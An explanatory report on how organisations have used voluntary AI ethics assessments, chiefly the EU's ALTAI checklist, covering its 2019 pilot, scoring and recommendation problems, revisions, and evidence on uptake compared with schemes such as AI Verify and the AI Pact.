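# How companies used voluntary AI ethics checklists, and what resulted

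## What voluntary AI ethics assessments are and how the EU list works

A voluntary AI ethics assessment is a set of questions that an organisation answers about one of its own AI systems without being legally required to. The questions turn ethical requirements, such as fairness or human control, into things the organisation can check. The most prominent example is the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), which a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published in July 2020 as a document and a web tool. Companies and research projects have since tried it on systems including an emergency brake for cars, a smart mirror for older people living at home, and the product recommendations on a second-hand marketplace.

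### Why principles became questions

By the late 2010s researchers, governments and international bodies had written many statements of AI ethics. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, a medical paper, names the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and the OECD guidelines among others, and observes that much of this work emphasised commitments to values like fairness and transparency. Two companies can both endorse fairness and then do quite different things about it, or nothing. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) points out that differences in how people interpret a principle only become clear when somebody tests it in a particular setting, and that it remained unclear who should do the monitoring. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) adds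 that organisations adopted principles as a first step and too often concluded that it was the only step.

Questions are harder than principles to endorse and then forget. A company that says "we value privacy" commits to very little, but if asked "can a user report a privacy problem?", it may have to answer, awkwardly, no. By asking such questions, the EU list moved the discussion from principles to processes, procedures and protocols, which Radclyffe and colleagues consider its main advance.

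The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018, with 52 members from academia, industry and civil society. The group circulated a draft of its ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines concentrate on ethics and robustness rather than law, and the group broke these two down into seven requirements. It published a pilot list of questions with the guidelines, which organisations tested in the second half of 2019. The group then shortened and reworded the list into ALTAI, which it presented on 17 July 2020, the month its mandate ended.

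The table gives one paraphrased question from the list for each requirement. The questions come from selections by Radclyffe and colleagues and by Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

| Requirement | What it covers | An example, in plain words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | People keep control and make informed decisions | Is there a stop button, or another safe way to abort an operation? |
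| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, secure and fails safely | What happens when the system returns a result with low confidence? |
| Privacy and data governance | Personal data stay protected and of good quality | Can people withdraw their consent? |
| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions | Do users of a chatbot know that they are not talking to a human? |
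| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system works for everyone and avoids unfair bias | Can people with disabilities use the interface? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on work, society and the environment | How much energy does the system use? |
| Accountability | Somebody answers for the system, and others can check it | Could an independent third party audit it? |

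On human oversight, the EU's experts distinguish a human "in the loop", who can intervene in every decision; a human "on the loop", who intervenes during design and monitors the system in operation; and a human "in command", who oversees the whole and can switch it off. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied these categories to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian ahead. SMIRK brakes without the driver's approval because there would be no time to get it, so the human is on the loop. Because nobody could step in at the moment of braking, they argued, the developers needed proper training in how to exercise oversight.

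### Checklists, audits and what lies between

ALTAI is a checklist, a fixed series of items that an organisation goes through to evaluate its own system. It is a self-assessment because the organisation answers the items itself, and nobody outside checks the answers.

An impact assessment starts with the people whom a particular use of a system might affect, and should be done before that use begins. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), a team with varied specialisms discusses why the organisation wants the algorithm, what goes into it, how people will use it and which fundamental rights it affects. Each question comes with guidance on who should take part. The purpose is to stop an organisation from using an algorithm before it has thought through the consequences. In practice, an impact assessment can become hard to distinguish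 from a checklist. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) covers the assessments that the EU's AI Act now requires of some organisations, and warns that the temptation to reduce them to a simple checklist is strong and dangerous.

In an external audit, people independent of the organisation carry out the evaluation, with access to documents, test results and perhaps the system itself. Radclyffe and colleagues note that self-assessment is simple and cheap but departs from the usual auditing norm that people do not evaluate their own work. They add that an outsider may notice remedies that would not occur to the people who built the system.

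A certificate formally states that a system or an organisation has met a standard. It lets customers see this without repeating the work behind it, and its value depends on that work. When the experts released ALTAI, Inside Privacy noted that the list was not mandatory and that companies had no scheme, not even self-certification, for signalling that they adhered to it.

### Working through ALTAI

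Before starting the ALTAI, an organisation should carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights* page offers sample questions, such as whether the system could discriminate against people on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin or disability, whether it respects children's rights, and whether it could limit people's freedom to demonstrate or join a union. Radclyffe and colleagues object that private companies do not commonly do such assessments, and that the result has no effect on the ALTAI score. A company could find that its system breaches fundamental rights, or skip the assessment altogether, and still get the same diagram at the end. They reasonably call this an urgent oversight.

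Next the organisation opens an account and starts a list, which it can save and edit. The website carries a notice that it is a prototype and that users should not enter personal information or intellectual property.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends that a team answer the questions, including the system's designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, the front-end staff who will work with the system, legal or compliance officers, and management. A team is useful because the person who knows where the training data came from seldom knows what the contract with the supplier allows, and neither may know what a nurse does when the screen freezes. But the team is optional. In SHAPES, an EU-funded project testing technology for people over 60, one coordinator filled in the tool on behalf of each pilot.

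*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions in the list, many with sub-questions. Some appear only after certain earlier answers. Most are multiple choice and some take free text. A glossary and extracts from the 2019 guidelines help explain the terms. The experts meant the list to be used flexibly, so an organisation may leave out what does not fit its system and add what is missing. Borg and colleagues, for instance, left out the questions about users forming unhealthy attachments to an AI system, because they were assessing an emergency brake and people do not become attached to one.

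Colours separate the questions by function:

- White questions describe the system, for example whether it interacts with the public.
- Blue questions feed the recommendations.
- Red questions invite the organisation to rate itself on a requirement. Rajamäki and colleagues give the scale: 0 for "non-existing", 1 for "completely inadequate", 2 for "almost adequate", 3 for "adequate" and 4 for "fully adequate".

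So at least part of the score is the organisation's opinion of itself, expressed as a number.

When the team has finished, the tool generates a radar diagram and a list of recommendations. The diagram has one spoke for each of the seven requirements, and a higher score puts the point on that spoke further from the centre. The method for turning answers into scores is not public. Radclyffe and colleagues could not tell how much weight each question carries or what the tool does with free-text answers, and Rajamäki and colleagues also found no published method.

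The scores and recommendations do not have to agree. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports an assessment of a voice assistant for workers in a Whirlpool factory. The assistant scored lower on human agency and societal well-being than on the other requirements, yet the tool produced no recommendations for either. The researchers suspected that the scores were low because some questions did not apply to a factory or had no accurate answer option. The colour code may also explain the mismatch. If scores depend largely on red questions and recommendations on blue ones, a low score need not come with recommendations. Rajamäki and colleagues state that a high score goes with a high number of recommendations, which is the reverse of what one would expect from a measure of how well a system meets the requirements. The formula is unpublished,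 so users have no good way to check how scores and recommendations are related.

Both outputs are confidential and available only to the user. In an accompanying disclaimer, the experts offer no guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI complies with the seven requirements, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on the results. They say the scores serve only to help an organisation find areas for improvement, so a full diagram does not mean that a company's system complies.

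### One question, from answer to recommendation

One question under privacy and data governance is whether the organisation has set up "mechanisms that allow flagging issues related to privacy", that is, a way for users or employees to report that the system is mishandling personal data.

*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) describes how a Norwegian company that runs a marketplace for used goods assessed its product recommender. The company had bought the system ready-made, and it uses people's browsing, earlier purchases and demographic characteristics. Two employees, one in senior management and one in a senior technical role, completed the list together. On the resulting diagram, privacy and data governance scored about 4, the same as transparency and well above all other areas.

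One recommendation was "Consider establishing mechanisms that allow flagging issues related to privacy or data protection", which restates the question as an instruction. The two employees had presumably answered that no such mechanism existed, but this is a guess, because Tokas and colleagues found that users cannot trace a recommendation back to the answers behind it. The high score did not show that anything was missing.

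Two of the three SHAPES pilots that Rajamäki and colleagues studied received almost identically worded advice. One was a rehabilitation tool that uses a camera to follow patients' movements while they exercise at home. The other used smartwatches and phones to monitor the heart rate and blood pressure of people with chronic diseases. A privacy failure in either could expose sensitive health information, but the assessment tool's recommendation does not vary with the stakes. Radclyffe and colleagues list the tool's failure to consider how risky a system is compared with others as one of its weaknesses.

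The marketplace's employees would have to decide for themselves who receives the reports, how quickly that person must respond, and what the company can do when the fault lies inside a component that it bought and cannot inspect. The recommendation is sensible and would help a company that had never thought about the matter, but it is only a reminder, and no one at the marketplace had to act on it.

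### What has to happen for an assessment to reduce harm

The path from a web form to a safer product has several places where it can break. A voluntary assessment reduces harm under four conditions:

1. The organisation uses it.
2. The organisation answers the questions accurately.
3. The organisation acts on the answers.
4. Outsiders can tell whether it did.

Each of the first three depends on the one before, so moderate losses at each add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of eligible organisations use a list, half of those answer accurately, and half of the accurate ones change something as a result. The list has then led to changes at 5% of the organisations it was meant for, and those changes may not all be improvements.

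Developers can act on an assessment's answers while changing very little. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, a system that helps dental experts estimate a person's age from X-rays. Its lowest ALTAI score, 3.66, was for human agency and oversight. The developers replied that AgeX only assists experts, who make the decisions, and they added a disclaimer to the software affirming respect for human autonomy. For five of the other requirements, they concluded that no modifications were necessary. The assessment did prompt the disclaimer, but reading it may not make experts who rely too heavily on the software's estimate rely on it any less.

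A company can make its product safer without outsiders seeing the work, but visibility gives it a reason to do so. If customers, investors and regulators cannot distinguish a company that did the assessment carefully from one that clicked through the form in an afternoon, the careful company gets no credit for the extra work. Under ALTAI's confidentiality rule, each organisation decides whether to publish its diagram and whom to show it to. Radclyffe and colleagues expect young companies in particular to withhold theirs, since a low score may be appropriate at that stage but still look bad in public. The published diagrams are therefore likely to be the flattering ones, and readers cannot check the answers behind them.

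## The 2019 pilot of the EU list

Before the experts settled on ALTAI's questions, they published a longer pilot list and asked organisations to try it and report problems. *EU Commission takes forward its work on ethical guidelines*, from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes the Commission's April 2019 invitation to industry, research institutes and public authorities. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The experts could learn from it which questions confused people, overlapped or took too long, but not whether answering them makes an AI system safer, because nobody tracked what happened to the systems.

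### Three ways to give feedback

The main channel was an online survey, which the Commission sent to everyone who registered. DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* mentions two public questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents. The split makes sense because the list covers subjects from hacking to consumer rights, and few people can answer for both. The European Commission explained in *News from the AI HLEG* (2019), an update on the expert group's meeting of 2 October, that the survey took respondents through the entire list with targeted questions.

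The experts also planned 50 in-depth interviews with organisations in different sectors, to learn what went wrong when people applied the list to particular uses of AI. DataEthics.eu confirms the number and describes the interviewees as selected companies. The European Commission calls them "representative organisations", which is a generous description because the experts chose them from organisations that had volunteered for an interview when they registered. The experts may still have covered a good spread of sectors.

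The third channel was the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum on AI policy. Anyone could post feedback or examples of good practice there, and the Commission passed these on to the experts.

An organisation could use more than one channel, and participants did not always distinguish between them afterwards. In *The EU takes on Trustworthy AI with ALTAI*, Munck (2020) describes his company, the governance software vendor 2021.AI, as one of 50 selected companies engaged in an "open workstream" on best practices. The 50 selected companies seem to be those interviewed, but the open workstream was the forum, so 2021.AI may have taken part in both.

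### How many took part

Four different totals are in circulation. They look inconsistent until one asks what each of them counts.

- **Over 300 organisations, June 2019.** These had expressed interest since April, according to the Commission announcement that appears in AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). The pilot opened on the day of the announcement, so this figure measures only curiosity.
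- **Over 100 questionnaires, October 2019.** The experts had received these and given them a preliminary analysis by the time of their October meeting.
- **Over 450 stakeholders, late 2019.** These had registered to test the list, as the law firm Reed Smith's *Is your AI trustworthy?* noted when the pilot had "a few more days" to run.
- **Over 350 stakeholders, July 2020.** This is the official total. The European Commission's *AI HLEG* (2020) announcement of ALTAI uses the word "participated", and the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* page uses "involved".

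The Commission did not define participation, so the 350 could include people who answered the whole survey, people who sat for an interview and people who posted a single comment on the forum. It did not claim that 350 companies tested the list on their AI systems. The simplest reading of the figures is that more than 450 signed up and about 100 of those did nothing further. A loss of under a quarter would be respectable for a voluntary exercise with a long questionnaire.

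The questionnaires are the best evidence of how many respondents worked through the whole list. The October count is a minimum, because it came about three fifths of the way through the pilot. At the same pace, the total would have reached roughly 160 by 1 December. It may have been higher, since submissions usually increase near a deadline and the experts may have had more in hand in October than they had analysed. But some organisations could have submitted two questionnaires, one from their engineers and one from their managers. The number of organisations that went through every item could therefore be anywhere from under 100 to nearly 350.

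The unit also changes between the announcements, from "organisations" in June to "stakeholders" later. A stakeholder can be a multinational, a university department or a trade association responding on behalf of a whole industry. MedTech Europe, which represents makers of medical technology, responded to the pilot and may count as one stakeholder, just as a four-person start-up would.

The Commission's pages on the pilot give no breakdown of participants by sector, size or country. This is a serious gap because the list was supposed to work for everyone, and outsiders cannot tell whether small companies struggled more than large ones or whether any hospital took part. In a comment on the October update, one reader complained about the health sector's limited representation in the expert group, which had just picked healthcare and manufacturing for sector-specific recommendations.

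Recruitment probably favoured organisations that already followed EU policy. In June 2019, DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, encouraged companies and institutions to sign up. It had held a seat on the expert group since 2018 (DIGITALEUROPE, 2020), so it was helping to find testers for a list it had helped draw up. This is a normal way to recruit for a pilot, but a manufacturer that bought an AI system from a supplier and had never heard of the expert group was unlikely to volunteer.

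### What participants criticised

According to the ALTAI website, the experts sorted the feedback under four headings: feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules and best practices. The website does not report how many participants raised each complaint or how strongly they felt about it. Several organisations published their own views during the pilot or soon after it, and these add some detail.

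Companies in regulated industries were naturally concerned about existing rules. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare* (2019), the association MedTech Europe pointed to the many regulations, frameworks and standards that already cover data privacy and security, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Medical devices also have their own EU regulation. The association also found that many concepts in the seven requirements overlap. When MedTech Europe (2019) announced its response to the pilot that December, it welcomed the list as a useful instrument and proposed adjustments.

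The pilot list gave the employees who filled it in little help in telling legal duties from good practice. Suppose a company makes software that reads scans, and an employee answers "no" to a question about data protection. The company may be breaking the law and should call its lawyers if the question restates a legal duty, but it may reasonably change nothing if the question describes good practice. The experts had deliberately kept law out of their guidelines. They offered no guidance on complying with existing law, stated that nothing in the document was legal advice, and reminded readers that all legal duties still applied. That choice was defensible, but their questions covered matters that the law also governs.

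Others wanted the questions to be less abstract. In its September 2019 brief *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, the think tank Centre for European Policy (cep) called the guidelines a useful first step and agreed that the list helps organisations put the requirements into practice. It asked for concrete examples to make this easier.

A more systematic response came from a task force on AI and cybersecurity at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels. Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, published the task force's evaluation on 22 January 2020, after the pilot had closed but while the experts were still revising. The pilot list had 131 items by their count. They set out the experts' items and followed them with analysis and suggestions, using criteria that amount to these questions:

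- Does the item refer to existing legislation, such as the GDPR or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, or only to moral principles?
- Does it allow for the ways in which attacks on AI differ from traditional cyberattacks?
- Does it suit systems with different levels of risk?
- Can developers and small companies easily measure and implement what it requires?
- Is it likely to create obstacles for industry?

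The criterion on attacks needs some explanation because AI systems face threats beyond the traditional intruder who steals a password or exploits a software bug. An attacker can also make an AI system fail without breaking in, by giving it an input designed to mislead it, or can corrupt the data it learns from. A company could truthfully report good passwords, prompt updates and a well-run firewall and still be exposed to both kinds of attack. General security questions are least useful to the people who most need a checklist, because those people do not already know to consider such attacks when they answer.

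The criterion on risk levels concerned the same problem that Radclyffe and colleagues later criticized in ALTAI. After the pilot, the Commission acknowledged that the list still needed to be tailored to particular contexts.

The task force's members wanted different things from the list. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin et al., 2021), the task force's final report, lists as members seventeen private organisations, eight EU institutions, five universities and think tanks, two civil society organisations and two international bodies. A criterion about obstacles for industry sounds like a company's concern. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation that contributed to the evaluation, said it aimed to propose additions to the list that would strengthen human rights protection. The experts had to satisfy both this request and the conflicting wish for a list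 that small companies could manage. CEPS (2020) acknowledged that the experts had a difficult job in producing a simple checklist for a complex issue.

By 2021 the task force had moved further from the experts' approach. It advised that standards and certification should support the reliability of AI rather than its trustworthiness. It argued that because AI systems are opaque and can learn, it is hard to judge whether one will keep behaving as expected in a given context. Its remedies included training a system against attacks by other AI systems, and running a clone alongside the original as a baseline so that people notice when the original's behaviour drifts. Both require continuing work on the system itself, whereas a team can answer an assessment list through discussion alone.

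Munck, writing as a participant, also thought that filling in the list gives a company a great start, but warned that this "is not enough in itself" and that the company next needs real-time monitoring. His company sells such monitoring and had built ALTAI into its product, so he had a commercial reason to say so. His point is still sound, and people with nothing to sell made similar ones.

These accounts come mostly from organisations whose main work is policy or governance. A team of engineers that gave up partway through the list would have had little reason to publish its views, though those views would have been valuable.

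### How the experts rewrote the list

The experts had planned to present the revised list in early 2020 but presented it that July. The ALTAI website describes nine changes that resulted from the feedback. Several are stylistic, such as consistent wording and more intuitive questions. The more substantial ones are a shorter list, jumps that let people skip questions, fewer overlaps, fewer adjectives open to interpretation, and a clear distinction between legal obligations and recommendations.

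ALTAI is shorter than the pilot list, but it is hard to tell by how much. CEPS counted 131 items in the pilot list, and ALTAI has 63 questions. If the 131 include sub-questions and the 63 do not, the list has shrunk by much less than half. The jumps may matter more than the length to the person filling it in.

The accountability questions show how editing changed the list. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) reproduces several of the new questions. The table paraphrases them alongside the earlier versions from the April 2019 guidelines.

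| Subject | Pilot list (2019) | ALTAI (2020) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audit | If the application affects fundamental rights or is safety-critical, can someone audit it independently? | Can independent third parties audit the system? |
| Redress, meaning a remedy for people whom the system harms | Is there an adequate set of mechanisms for redress? Do users and third parties receive information about it? | If the application can adversely affect individuals, has the organisation built redress into its design? |
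| Conflicts between values | Is there a mechanism for identifying trade-offs? How does the organisation decide on them, and does it document the decision? | Is there a process for continuously checking the system against the list? If so, does it cover conflicts and trade-offs? |

The experts removed the word "adequate" from the questions on redress because it had let each company decide how much was enough. They also added an opening condition so that companies whose systems cannot hurt anyone can skip the topic. Both changes respond to the feedback. But when the experts merged two questions into one, they dropped the part about telling people that redress exists, and people can't use a complaints procedure they don't know about.

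The audit question also became simpler. The pilot version applied only to systems with serious consequences. The new version applies to every system, so a company no longer has to work out whether its product affects fundamental rights. However, the same question now covers both a film recommender and a tool for sorting emergency patients, without indicating that the answer matters more for the patient tool.

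The new wording makes trade-offs a follow-up question. Only an organisation that has set up a process for monitoring its system against the list needs to consider whether that process covers conflicts between values. Organisations without such a process have a shorter form to complete, though they are the most likely to have overlooked these conflicts.

The experts separated law from recommendation most clearly under privacy. In the pilot list, they asked separately about measures such as encryption and about involving the company's data protection officer, and did not indicate whether any law required them. In ALTAI, they combined these with data protection impact assessments in one question and noted that some of the measures are mandatory under the GDPR. An employee can now tell that a "no" might be a legal problem. But the experts did not specify which measures are mandatory for a particular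 company, so the employee with the scan-reading software still has to ask a lawyer.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI also placed examples in text boxes beside the questions, according to its instructions. cep had requested something similar, although other participants may well have asked for the same thing. Some users still wanted the detail of the older material. Munck referred his readers to the ethics guidelines for a "complete and more detailed" list of questions.

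### What the pilot could not show

The experts designed the pilot to improve a questionnaire, and the design suited that purpose. Surveys show which questions many people find difficult, interviews show why, and a forum lets participants raise issues the organisers forgot to ask about. The revised list is easier to use than its predecessor, and much of the improvement came from the feedback.

CEPS judged that the exercise "looks successful overall" because more than 450 stakeholders had signed in and were contributing. That figure is a better measure of interest in EU policy on AI than of the list's quality, since people can register for a pilot and then report that its questions are useless.

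The feedback probably understates some problems because all the participants were volunteers. A company willing to work through 131 items and comment on them has time to spare and some interest in ethics. Companies that lacked either had no reason to register, and those that registered and found the list too long could stop. Even the volunteers reported feasibility as a problem, and it was presumably a bigger one for other companies.

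Participants also had a stake in the outcome, because the Commission had announced that the results would influence its next steps on AI policy. An industry association that expected regulation had reason to stress how much existing law already covered, while a rights organisation had reason to stress what was missing. Both could be right, and the experts needed to hear both views. But the feedback was partly argument about future rules, which makes it less reliable as evidence of how well the list worked.

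The three channels collected opinions about the questions, but the pilot's largest gap was that it did not measure the list's effects. The published design had no comparison group of organisations that built similar systems without the list, and no follow-up to check whether participants had changed their products. If a company fixed a biased model during the pilot, nobody could have said whether the list prompted the fix.

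The Commission could have measured this, at some expense. It could have helped a randomly chosen half of the 450 registrants to complete the list straight away, helped the other half six months later, and paid somebody to record what each half changed in the meantime. The second half could have used the list early, since it had been public since April, but few teams work through 131 items unprompted. Suppose that 20% of the teams without help made a safety improvement in those months, and 30% of the teams with help. With 225 teams in each group, that gap would be about two and a half times its standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance. The Commission would then have had decent evidence that the list has some effect. A gap of two or three points would have been too small to distinguish from chance, which would also have been worth knowing before recommending the list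 to every company in Europe.

The volunteers also tested an earlier version of the list than the one organisations use today. The web tool came out with ALTAI, more than seven months after the pilot closed, so most participants had probably never seen the scores and recommendations that puzzled later users.

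## How many organisations use these tools

Nobody seems to have published a count of the organisations that have completed ALTAI since its release in July 2020. A few dozen uses are on public record, many of them by EU-funded research projects. The true number is almost certainly higher, but probably still a small share of the organisations that build or use AI.

### What is known about ALTAI

The ALTAI web tool requires users to create an account, so its host could count accounts, but the total would be only a rough guide to how many organisations use it. A student can open an account out of curiosity, and five employees of the same company can open one each. Other organisations can use the document version, or buy a product with the questions built in, without opening an account. Because the results are confidential, the public learns that an organisation has completed the list only if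 the organisation writes about it.

The organisations that do so are mostly research groups. ETAPAS, an EU-funded project on ethical technology in public administration, searched the literature and found 26 papers on applications of ALTAI, in fields from food to the military. This is the best figure available, but it depends on who has a reason to publish. A university team can turn an assessment into a paper, but a company that makes invoicing software gains very little from publishing one. Some of the 26 papers may also discuss how ALTAI could help a sector without reporting a completed assessment.

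The OECD runs a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and invites users to describe their experience with them. The entry for the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* shows no use cases, but this is only weak evidence of low uptake, because companies gain little from submitting one.

Interviews give a different view. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK, all at organisations where AI was already part of the core business. Eight complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI, and eleven of a lack of AI-specific standards. ALTAI had already been free to use for years. The eight may not have heard of it, or may have thought it inadequate, and neither possibility suggests wide use. The other seven may also have lacked a tool but not mentioned it. The researchers recruited people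 through their own professional networks, so eight out of fifteen is weak evidence about companies in general.

Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, noted that little research had examined whether practitioners use such frameworks. Their study of 34 practitioners can't show how common this use is, because they looked for people who already knew the principles of trustworthy AI or had worked on them.

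Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many organisations could have used the list. The experts wrote ALTAI for organisations that develop, deploy, procure or use AI, which now includes almost any office with a chatbot subscription. If 5,000 organisations had completed the list, the rate would be 50% out of 10,000 AI developers, or 1% out of 500,000 organisations that use AI. A company counted as having completed it might also have assessed only one of its forty AI systems.

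### Use that a funder encouraged

Some organisations use ALTAI because they want a grant. In *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for applicants to EU funding programmes, the European Commission strongly encourages organisations that receive funding to use ALTAI to develop procedures for detecting and addressing risks. The guide's section on AI also applies to projects that use an AI system without developing one.

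Using ALTAI is optional, but applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, must submit an ethics self-assessment if they answer "yes" to anything in the table of ethics issues, according to Fernandez-Ranada's *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026). Applicants whose projects involve AI must explain, among other things, how they will avoid bias and how people will learn that they are dealing with an AI system. Ethics experts then screen the proposal. Scientific reviewers also judge the technical robustness of a proposed AI system when they rate the proposal's excellence, according to Karatzas's (2022) presentation on the programme's ethics rules.

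Applicants face reviewers with questions much like ALTAI's, and the funder's own guide recommends ALTAI by name. Completing it is formally voluntary, but applicants have good reason to think it is expected.

The Commission worded its encouragement to apply until the AI Act came into force, which it did in August 2024. In March 2026 Fernandez-Ranada was still referring applicants to the 2021 guide, so some of them presumably still follow the advice. The Commission holds all the proposals and could count how many mention ALTAI.

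This incentive makes the known users unusual. EU-funded projects such as SHAPES often have ethics specialists and a budget for reports, and they know a reviewer may read the result. Their experience is a poor guide to what a software company does when nobody has asked it for an assessment.

### What adapted versions reveal about the cost

Several groups have made ALTAI easier to use, which suggests that organisations found it difficult. EU projects that had applied the list told ETAPAS that it was complex and wasted time, and that respondents skipped many questions. Most questions looked simple, but answering them took infrastructure, tools and expertise that small firms might not have. ETAPAS had some reason to find fault with ALTAI because it was developing its own assessment method, but it conceded that its method takes more effort.

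Dignum, Nieves and colleagues (2021) cut ALTAI's 63 questions to 15 in *An abbreviated assessment list to support the Responsible Development and Use of AI*. They wrote the shorter list mainly for AI applications shared through an EU-funded online catalogue. Users choose one of three levels for each question or mark it as not applicable. Dignum and colleagues call the list a "quick scan" and say that it does not replace the full assessment.

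Their version saves organisations time but loses detail. The questions on technical robustness and safety cover security, how easily people can remove the system, and whether the code is open source, but none of the 15 questions covers the system's accuracy. Another question combines five user rights, including access to explanations and control over their own data, so a company that grants four of them gets the same middle score as a company that grants one.

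Six EU projects took the opposite approach and wrote a guide that adds further explanation, tools and worked examples to the list. AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tailoring approach*, which describes the guide, says that small companies "or even big firms" find ALTAI difficult to put into operation and adapt to their sector. A shorter list helps teams that have no time, but small companies often also need examples because they don't know what a good answer looks like.

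Newer tools require even less from users. The TAI Scan Tool, described in a 2025 paper of the same name, needs only minimal input and uses a language model that looks up relevant documents. *TAI Scan Tool* (2025) explains that small companies and start-ups put most of their resources into developing products. The current version gives an initial view of a system's risk level under the AI Act but leaves out much of the wider ethical assessment.

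The UK government met similar difficulties with AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool for organisations' AI governance. DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool government response* describes a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and particularly sought the views of start-ups and small firms. In response, a group convened by the law firm Cripps warned that most small organisations would not understand the term "AI systems record" (a list of the AI tools an organisation uses), which appears in the tool's first question. RAI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise found that organisations adopt such toolkits unevenly, particularly among small and medium-sized firms.

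### Who joins other voluntary schemes

Other schemes publish participation figures, but joining can mean very different things. AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first developed. When IMDA launched a foundation to support it, TechNode Global reported that the foundation had seven premier members and more than 60 general members. The premier members were IMDA, Aicadium, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce, and the general members included Adobe, Meta, Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS.

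These organisations could join the AI Verify Foundation without testing a product. In the foundation's *What our general members say*, Adobe welcomes the chance to work with government bodies, and Advai, an AI safety and security company, wants to promote robust testing. A company can have either motive without ever running the toolkit on its own systems. In May 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced that the foundation would start accrediting outside firms that test AI systems, according to the EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The number of systems those firms test would be a better measure of use than the number of members.

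Companies that sign the EU's AI Pact pledge to start preparing for the AI Act before its duties apply to them. More than 100 had signed when the Commission announced the first group in September 2024, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Apple or Meta. Signers promise future work, so this figure is more comparable to the number who registered for the 2019 pilot than to a count of completed assessments.

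The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process code, a set of G7 commitments for developers of advanced AI, requires more of participants, who answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks. The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had reported by the end of the first round in spring 2025. That is far fewer than signed the AI Pact, but outsiders can read what each of them reported. Uptake is also easier to estimate for this framework, and for the safety commitments that frontier AI companies have made, because few companies develop the most advanced models and anyone can check which of them have not taken part.

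### What company surveys add

Surveys of company practice rarely cover ALTAI, but they give some idea of how common AI assessments of any kind are. *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), from the AI Company Data Initiative run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, measures companies against UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI so that investors can compare them. According to Altiorem's summary, also titled *Responsible AI in practice*, 72% of companies do not report conducting any impact assessment for AI, though some of them may do so privately.

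Of the 28% of companies that do report one, 7% carry out human rights impact assessments, which is about 2% of all the companies. Organisations are supposed to do a very similar assessment before they start ALTAI, so few of these companies seem to be following the full procedure, at least in public.

In White & Case's *2025 global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2025), a much higher share of respondents (79%) said that their organisation had controls to ensure that its AI is trustworthy and reliable. White & Case, a law firm that advises companies on compliance, put the question only to the 159 respondents who had already said that their organisation considers AI in its risk management. If those 159 were half of everyone surveyed, and nobody else had controls, the overall share would be about 40%.

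In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and concluded that companies have steadily adopted more toolkits, guidelines and policies for responsible AI. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in how the industry looks. They are nevertheless frank about the problems, including a lack of training and uneven support from management.

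The reviewed studies are better evidence of the direction of change than of the share of organisations using these tools. The interview studies had 27 participants on average, about 80% of the 161 studies included people from the United States, and only nine included people from Asia. Comparisons over time can also mislead when researchers question different people in each round. Vaast's study in the review avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but people can do that without completing an assessment.

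### Why users look better than non-users

Survey respondents and companies that adopt voluntary tools are both self-selected. The Moritz College of Law's *Large Companies provided most of the responses* reports that most respondents to its survey on responsible AI management came from companies with at least 1,000 employees. It suggests that larger companies may be doing more in this area and so have been more likely to respond.

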